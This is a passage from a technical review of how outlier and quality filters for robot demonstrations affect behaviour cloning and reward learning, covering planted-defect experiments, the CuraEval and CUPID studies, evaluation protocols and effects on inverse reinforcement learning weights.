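Suppose 100 people cross the yard, and three of them start at a side gate where the shortest route crosses gravel, but all three go around the gravel. A filter that drops the 5% of runs least like the others could easily drop all three, because nobody else starts there. The remaining runs contain no evidence about gravel, so the fit leaves the gravel weight at its starting value.

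An outlier score gives similar runs similar scores, so a filter that uses it tends to keep or remove them together. A filter that wrongly removed 20% of good runs independently at random would remove all three only 0.8% of the time.

Keeping a bad run often does less harm than removing a good one. With 95 dry runs and 5 wet ones, the puddle weight is −2.94, and one more wet run changes it only to −2.76. But at the side gate, a bad run would be one of only four, so keeping it or removing a good run by mistake could do serious harm. Collecting more runs from that gate would help more than adjusting the filter's threshold.

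Lecué and Lerasle distinguish data errors from observations that are rare but important, such as tumours in medical images or the first signs of the ozone hole. They consider it dangerous to remove data before deciding what to estimate, because the same observation can be typical for one purpose and unusual for another. The side-gate runs may have an unusual length, but they contain the information the designer needs about gravel.

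Methods that never delete a run can still fail to learn from it. Liu and colleagues warn that weighting each action by how well the current policy predicts it can wrongly reduce the influence of informative examples. Their own method probably has a milder version of this problem. If 2% of the pairs come from a rare situation, only about 6% of batches of three contain one, and the policy's poor predictions on those pairs make these batches less likely to be the median.

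Researchers don't seem to have directly measured how much performance drops when a filter removes the only demonstrations of a rare situation. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) distinguishes demonstrations that look unusual from those that harm a policy, and *CUPID* (2025) found that selecting training data by some quality scores gave worse data than selecting it at random.

*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) suggests a way to recognise some of the runs worth protecting. It trains an adversary to reduce a policy's performance by making small changes to its actions, then uses the results to score how critical each state is. A designer could have a person review any run that passes through a critical state before deleting it. But if the policy never reaches the side gate during these tests, the scores will be little help in judging how critical the gravel there is.

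## How well filters work in controlled tests on robot data

Real datasets rarely come with a list of their bad demonstrations, so a filter can remove the wrong ones without anyone noticing. Researchers can test a filter by planting defects in the data or by using demonstrations from people whose skill is known. Two comparisons from 2026 took these approaches with simulated robot arms. Both studied curation, which means scoring demonstrations and keeping only some of them for training. They trained cloned policies on the kept demonstrations and measured how often the robot succeeded, so they did not test the accuracy of reward weights.

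### Planted defects in simulated demonstrations

For *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, published in June 2026, Aarav Bedi of the University of California, Berkeley, used a simple simulator in which a scripted controller picked up an object and carried it to a goal. Bedi then deliberately spoiled 40% of the runs. One dataset had subtle defects, such as shaky movements, a fast tremor or a run cut to about half its length. In the other, the gripper opened while the arm was carrying the object, so the object fell.

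Bedi ranked the runs by each of seven scores computed without the labels. For each score, he trained policies on 150 of the highest-ranked runs, so every policy had the same amount of data.

Two of the scores are general-purpose outlier detectors. An isolation forest builds many random trees. To build each tree, it picks a feature at random, such as the average size of the actions, cuts that feature's range at a random point, and repeats this within each part until every run is alone. Unusual runs need fewer cuts. If five runs have the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0 on the chosen feature, the first cut isolates the last run 92.5% of the time. The score averages the number of cuts over all the trees.

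Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far a run is from the few runs most similar to it. Bedi's version compared where the arm went and what actions it took, whereas the isolation forest used only the actions. Nearest-neighbour distance can miss bad runs that resemble each other. With five neighbours, six identical bad runs would each have a distance of zero, the best possible score.

| Score | What it measures | AUROC, subtle | AUROC, early release | Success, subtle | Success, early release |
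|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | How unusual the actions are | 0.97 | 0.54 | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the most similar runs | 0.87 | 0.86 | – | 48.0% |
| Trajectory alignment | Agreement with the overall pattern of movement | 0.53 | 0.76 | – | 37.3% |
| Length | Number of steps | 0.63 | 0.50 | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | Evenness of the speed | 0.48 | 0.24 | 70.0% | 27.3% |
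| Entropy | Variation in the actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| Ensemble | Several action statistics combined | 0.00 | 0.29 | 56.0% | 32.0% |
| No filter | – | – | – | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Perfect filter | – | – | – | 72.0% | 62.7% |

The isolation forest found nearly all the subtle defects, and policies trained on the data it filtered did about as well as those trained on clean runs. It was little better than guessing at detecting runs where the gripper released too early, probably because opening the gripper at the wrong moment barely changes a run's overall action statistics.

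Nearest-neighbour distance detected early releases well but raised success only from 36% to 48%, which closes 45% of the gap to perfect filtering (the paper reports a third). One reason is that a filter with an AUROC of 0.86 still keeps many bad runs. If the scores of good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width and the filter keeps the best-scoring 60% of the data, about 18% of the kept runs are bad. With trajectory alignment's AUROC of 0.76, about 25% are.

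The success rates are much less certain than the AUROCs. Bedi trained each policy with only three random seeds, and on the subtle defects the standard deviation between seeds reached 20 percentage points. This variation may explain why smoothness still led to 70% success on those defects, even though it detected them no better than chance. The test also covered only one task, in a simulator without realistic contact physics. Bedi deliberately chose one family of defects that shows up in the actions and another that shows up mainly in the arm's path, which partly explains why the action-only scores failed on early releases.

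### Why some scores were inverted

An AUROC of 0.00 means that a score ranked essentially every bad run above every good one. Bedi's entropy score treated varied actions as a sign of useful exploration, but shaking and tremor also make actions more varied. The ensemble included the same statistic, which moved bad runs up its ranking.

Filtering with an inverted score does more harm than filtering at random. Under the same bell-curve assumption, keeping the top-scoring 60% of runs when the score has an AUROC of 0.24 raises the share of bad runs from 40% to about 54%. In the experiment, policies trained on the smoothest runs succeeded 27% of the time on the early-release data, compared with 36% without a filter, although this difference could be due to the random seeds.

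Reversing the entropy score would have detected the subtle defects almost perfectly, but a designer would have to know in advance whether to reverse it. In a follow-up experiment, Bedi counted low variation as good, and the score again ranked demonstrations the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.28 on early releases.

### When better detection does not give a better policy

The follow-up, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), used LIBERO, a benchmark with more realistic physics. The robot had to carry a bowl to a plate. The dataset had 16 clean runs and 64 in which the robot released the bowl early. Each filter kept the 60 runs it ranked highest.

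| Score | AUROC, whole runs | AUROC, equal lengths | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | 0.96 | 0.80 | 13.3% |
| Ensemble of smoothness and gripper timing | 1.00 | 0.76 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.00 | 0.71 | 58.9% |
| Trajectory alignment | 1.00 | 0.64 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.98 | 0.45 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 1.00 | 0.44 | 3.3% |
| Entropy, reversed | 0.00 | 0.28 | 77.8% |
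| No filter | – | – | 3.3% |
| Clean runs only | – | – | 93.3% |

The near-perfect AUROCs for whole runs came from differences in run length. Successful runs ended after about 325 steps, while runs in which the robot dropped the bowl continued to the 500-step limit, so a score could separate them by length alone. When Bedi cut every run to 324 steps, the isolation forest went from perfect detection to slightly worse than chance.

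After this correction, the score that best detected defective runs led to nearly the worst policies, and AUROC was almost unrelated to policy success across all seven scores. Gripper timing ranks runs by how late the gripper opens, so it also kept the defective runs with the latest drops.

This is weaker evidence against detection than it looks. Each filter kept 60 runs, but only 16 in the dataset were clean, so even a perfect ranking would have left at least 44 defective runs. Policies trained on mostly defective runs still succeeded up to 91% of the time. The likely explanation is that a small change in the mix of runs decides whether the policy opens the gripper too soon. The results for nearest-neighbour distance fit this explanation, since their standard deviation of 41.7 points is what two seeds near 88% and one at zero would produce. Bedi fitted nearest-neighbour distance, the isolation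 forest and trajectory alignment to clean demonstrations, which a designer may not have.

Choosing a score for each phase of a task was never the best strategy in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026), which tested three LIBERO tasks with five seeds each. The reason to treat phases separately is that an error may affect only one of them, as an early release affects only the lift. For each phase, Bedi chose the score that had led to the best policy in a trial, then averaged the four rankings. On the third task, this method reached 22.7% success, compared with 48.0% when the same score was used for every phase and 30.7% when one score was used for the whole run.

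Bedi attributes this to dilution, since the lift contains all the evidence of the defect but counts for only a quarter of the final ranking. The result doesn't count against removing individual bad subtasks, as Sojib and colleagues do in GiB, because that method doesn't average a bad subtask with the good ones. The comparison was also noisy. On one task, the same strategy succeeded 0% of the time with one seed and 100% with three others, and policies trained without a filter (64%) did slightly better than those trained on the runs with the best whole-run scores (58%).

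### Human demonstrators of mixed skill

Planted defects are usually more clear-cut than the differences between real people. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) instead used human demonstrations from robomimic, a standard benchmark. For each main task, six people of three skill levels had recorded 300 runs, all successful. In the Can task, the robot puts a can in a bin. In the harder Square task, it fits a square nut onto a peg.

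Filtering changes both the quality and the amount of the data. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues compared each filtered dataset with a random subset of the same size and with all 300 runs. If the filtered dataset outperforms the random subset, the filter has chosen better runs than chance would. For a designer who already has all 300 runs, filtering improves success only if the filtered dataset outperforms the full one.

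The table shows success rates on Square with Diffusion Policy, a widely used form of behaviour cloning that generates actions by removing noise from random ones. Trained on all 300 runs, it succeeded 79.7% of the time.

| Runs kept by | 75 runs | 150 runs | 225 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest length | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Lowest spectral power of position | 66.0% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
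| Lowest spectral power of velocity | – | 72.8% | 82.4% |
| Smoothness | 63.3% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| Least jerk | – | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Influence on success (CUPID) | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Geometric diversity | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| Signature diversity | 47.0% | 73.2% | 74.3% |

With this many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so Xu and colleagues used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Three selections still beat random choice: the 150 shortest runs, the 150 with the least jerk, and the 225 with the lowest spectral power of velocity. However, the random result for each size came from a single subset, so an unlucky draw could have made the filters look better than they were.

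No filter significantly beat training on all the data here, on Can, or on Square with a second kind of cloned policy. Filtering may still help, since the 95% confidence interval for the 225 runs with the lowest spectral power of velocity ran from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 6.4. On Can, there was little room to improve because the policy trained on all the data already succeeded 96.7% of the time.

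### A spectral score that mostly measures length

The spectral score in this comparison is the one that Sojib and colleagues use to find jerky runs, which Parseval's theorem ties to length. Xu and colleagues worked out the exact relation for a run with T positions x(t):

W = Σₖ |X(k)|² = T Σₜ ‖x(t)‖² = T² × (average of ‖x(t)‖²),

where X(k) is the strength of frequency k. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order of the positions.

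Suppose a hand moves along a line through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. The squares of the positions add up to 30, so W = 4 × 30 = 120. If the hand jerks back and forth through 1, 4, 2 and 3, the power at the highest frequency rises from 4 to 16, but the power at the lower frequencies falls by the same amount, so W is still 120. If the hand moves smoothly and then rests at 4 for one more step, W rises to 5 × 46 = 230.

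On each robomimic task, the average squared position varied by only about 4% between runs, so W was nearly proportional to the square of the length. On Square, the rank correlation between the spectral score and length was 0.999, and the two selected exactly the same 150 runs. (They led to slightly different success rates because the training runs were separate.)

A score that mostly measures length can still be useful if poor demonstrators are slow. In the original experiments, Sojib and colleagues applied it to demonstrations from 15 non-experts, who made many failed attempts and corrections. Removing half of the demonstrations raised success from 31% to 86% on Can and from 44% to 79% on Square. They did not train policies on random halves for comparison, but a random half seems unlikely to produce gains this large. On the robomimic version of Square, the same filter raised success only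 from 87% to 90%. In a study with five older adults who taught a robot to open a microwave, keeping 60% of each person's demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%.

The smoothness score, called spectral arc length, does use the order of the positions. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, define it as

SAL = −Σₖ √((fₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)²),

where fₖ is a frequency and Lₖ is the logarithm of the strength of the hand's speed at that frequency. The sum is the length of the curve that plots strength against frequency. Shaky movement makes the curve bumpier and longer, which lowers the score. Longer runs also have more terms in the sum, so this score may depend on length too. In Bedi's LIBERO test, the AUROC of a similar smoothness score fell from 0.98 to 0.45 when all runs had the same length.

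Kulkarni and colleagues found that policies trained on the 50 smoothest of 300 runs succeeded 72% of the time on Square, slightly below the 76% for policies trained on all the runs. On Transport, a harder task for two arms, the same filter raised success from 39% to 55%. They also tested the filter on a real robot pushing a block and compared it with random selection. Policies trained on the 50 smoothest runs succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 52% for 50 random runs and 68% for all 200 runs. The filter's advantage over random selection is large, but it gained only four more successes in 25 trials than the full dataset.

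### Selecting for diversity kept the worst runs

The two diversity scores in CuraEval did much worse than random choice when only 75 runs remained. They measure how much the variety H of a dataset D falls when one run τᵢ is missing:

sᵢ = H(D) − H(D without τᵢ).

Keeping the runs with the highest sᵢ selects those least like the others, the opposite of what an outlier filter does. On Square, the geometric version kept 51 runs by lower-skill operators and 2 by higher-skill ones. The kept runs averaged 403 steps, compared with 269 in the full dataset. Success was 41.7%, compared with 62.5% when runs were chosen at random. Two more random subsets scored 60.7% and 59.8%, so a lucky draw doesn't explain the difference. On Can, success fell from 94.7% with random choice to 74.0%.

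In this dataset, skilled operators tended to move alike and the unusual runs mostly came from less skilled ones, which fits the idea behind outlier filters. But CuraEval did not test an isolation forest or nearest-neighbour distance, so it doesn't show how much removing the outliers would have helped.

Operator skill was not the only cause of the loss. With the other diversity measure, two selection procedures both chose 35 lower-skill, 24 middle-skill and 16 higher-skill runs, but their success rates differed. Ranking every run once gave 47% success, while adding runs one at a time, each chosen to increase the variety of the set so far, gave 58%. Ranking runs only once can keep several that are unusual in the same way.

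Xu and colleagues tested simplified versions of published diversity measures, so their results do not show that the original methods fail. One of these versions is based on an objective introduced in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026). That paper says that selecting demonstrations by quality should work better than selecting them by diversity when a dataset mixes good and poor ones.

### How a new evaluation protocol reversed a gain

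Xu and colleagues first evaluated each policy at several points in training, with 50 trials at each point, and reported the highest score. They later switched to 200 trials of the final policy and used the same set of evaluation trials for every method. The table compares the two protocols on Square, with the same three training seeds for both.

| Policy and protocol | All 300 runs | Shortest 225 runs | Difference |
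|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, old | 76.7% | 86.7% | +10.0 |
| Diffusion Policy, new | 80.5% | 79.5% | −1.0 |
| Recurrent network, old | 76.0% | 82.7% | +6.7 |
| Recurrent network, new | 67.2% | 66.2% | −1.0 |

Under the new protocol, the filter's estimated effect is slightly negative for both kinds of policy, but the confidence intervals include both gains and losses.

Reporting only the highest score among several versions of a policy tends to overstate performance, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If 20 versions each have a true success rate of 80% and each is tested in 50 trials, the highest score will be about 90% on average. Diversity You Can Actually Measure reports the highest score among 20 versions. This inflates the results for policies trained on filtered and unfiltered data alike, but the effect may be larger for the policy whose performance varies more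 during training.

Choosing the best version cannot be the whole explanation, because Diffusion Policy trained on all the data scored lower under the old protocol than under the new one. Sampling error probably contributed. For a policy with 80% success, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points with 50 trials and 2.8 with 200. Xu and colleagues changed all three parts of the protocol at once, so their results do not show which change mattered most.

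### Estimating a demonstration's influence on the policy

*CUPID*, by Agia, Sinha and colleagues, estimates how a policy would perform if a given run were left out of its training data. This differs from checking whether the run looks unusual. Measuring the effect of leaving out each of 300 runs directly would mean training 300 more policies. *CUPID* instead uses one trained policy and a set of that policy's own attempts at the task, which someone has labelled as successes or failures.

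The estimate uses an influence function. Let J be the policy's expected return, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and let ℓ(τ) be the cloning loss on demonstration τ. The influence of τ is

I(τ) = −∇J · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(τ).

The gradient ∇ℓ(τ) determines the direction in which training on τ moves the policy's parameters, and H, the curvature of the total loss, determines how far they move. The product with ∇J measures whether that move makes success more likely. Removing τ from a dataset of n runs should change the return by about −I(τ)/n.

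In the yard example, a cloned policy trained on 19 dry runs and 1 wet one gets wet 5% of the time. If staying dry scores +1 and getting wet scores −1, its expected return is 0.9. The wet run has an influence of −1.9 and each dry run has an influence of +0.1, so the formula predicts that removing the wet run raises the return by 0.095 and removing a dry run lowers it by 0.005. Retraining without those runs gives almost the same changes, +0.100 and −0.005.

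The signs of CUPID's influences depend entirely on the success labels. If the designer wanted wet wheels, every influence would change sign. CUPID therefore uses outside information about the goal, unlike the scores that use only the demonstrations.

For a large network, CUPID estimates ∇J from the labelled attempts. A demonstration scores higher if it makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, and lower if it makes the actions in failed attempts more likely. In one real task, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations showed the bin being slid, and 40 showed it being picked up and repositioned. The researchers then changed how weight was distributed in the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The policy trained on all the demonstrations slid the bin every time and always failed. Training on the demonstrations CUPID selected raised the success rate to between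 84% and 88%. Filtering by movement quality did not solve the problem, because the pick-and-place demonstrations varied more and so received lower scores.

CUPID also raised the success rate from 44% to 84% on a task where the robot took a book from a shelf. In simulation, a version of CUPID that also considered movement quality matched or beat the benchmark's usual policy on Transport with less than a third of the data. But on Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

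CuraEval's results with CUPID agree with this. On Square, training on the 150 runs with the highest influence gave 77.2% success, compared with 70.7% for the random subset and 79.7% for all the data. With 225 runs, CUPID scored 82.0%, and the confidence interval for its advantage over the full dataset ran from −1.5 to +6.1 points. Sojib and colleagues found a larger loss on Square with half the data, from 87% to 77%. CuraEval did not test CUPID on Transport or the real-robot tasks, where CUPID had reported its main gains.

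Xu and colleagues found that CUPID's rankings were unstable. When they computed influences with three separately trained policies, using 100 attempts from each, the rank correlations between the resulting lists were only 0.16 to 0.31. The CUPID paper reports that 25 to 50 attempts are enough on Square, but it judged this by the average quality of the selected runs, which can stay the same even if the selected runs change. Computing the three lists took about 36 hours on a graphics processor, while ranking runs by length takes almost no computing time.

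Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use a few trusted demonstrations instead of labelled attempts. Their method, QoQ, gives each state-action pair in the training data the score

score(s, a) = max over trusted pairs (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a),

where g is the gradient of log π(a | s), scaled to length 1. A high score means that learning this action would also make the policy better at predicting some trusted action. QoQ takes the maximum because most trusted pairs are irrelevant to any given step. If a grasping step has a similarity of 0.9 with a trusted grasp and −0.1 with nine other trusted steps, the average is 0 but the maximum is 0.9. QoQ then averages the scores over each run and keeps the runs with the highest averages.

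In simulation, Lee and colleagues mixed 100 successful runs with 100 failed ones and used 10 successful runs as the trusted set. Policies trained on the runs that the QoQ filter selected succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing filter. On a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

These gains do not conflict with CuraEval's results, because QoQ had an easier problem. Half or nearly half of its data were failures, it had trusted examples of success, and the researchers set the number of runs to keep. Every run in CuraEval was successful, and Xu and colleagues did not test QoQ.

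### What carries over to reward weights

The AUROCs depend only on the demonstrations and the score, so they apply to inverse reinforcement learning as much as to cloning. An isolation forest that misses early releases will miss them whatever the designer does with the remaining runs. Tests of inverse reinforcement learning also need random subsets of equal size, enough trials and an evaluation protocol fixed in advance.

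The effects on success may not carry over from cloning to reward learning. The cloned policy in Bedi's experiment copied runs that dropped the object and succeeded only 36% of the time. Suppose 40% of the runs drop the object, and treat each run as a single choice between delivering and dropping it. Maximum entropy IRL then gives delivery a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. This is much too small, but it is positive, so a robot that plans with this reward would still deliver the object if no other feature affected its choice. If the robot had to trade delivery off against other features, the low weight could change its choice.

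Discarding good runs may also do less harm when fitting a few reward weights than when cloning a policy. A cloned policy needs examples throughout the task, which is one reason random subsets did worse than the full dataset on Square. Fitting a few weights may take far less data, as long as the remaining runs still cover every feature that matters.

A filter that helps cloning can still distort reward weights. Suppose 88 people cross the yard by a 60-metre route and 12 by an 80-metre one. The fitted weight on distance is ln(12/88)/2, or about −1.0 per ten metres. Removing the five longest runs changes it to ln(7/88)/2 = −1.27. If the puddle weight stays at −2.94, the longest detour the robot will accept to stay dry falls from 29 metres to 23. Keeping only the shortest 75% of runs would remove every 80-metre run and send the distance weight to minus infinity. The same filter would merely make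 a cloned policy favour the direct route.

A comparable head-to-head test of filters for IRL is hard to find. Zheng and colleagues measured the detection of bad runs and the error in the learned reward, but only for versions of Bayesian IRL. Perdikis measured how three kinds of noise change the reward, but did not try to filter out the noise. A direct IRL equivalent of CuraEval would apply the same filters to human demonstrations, fit reward weights to each selection and to random subsets of the same size, and test the resulting rewards in places where nobody had demonstrated the task.
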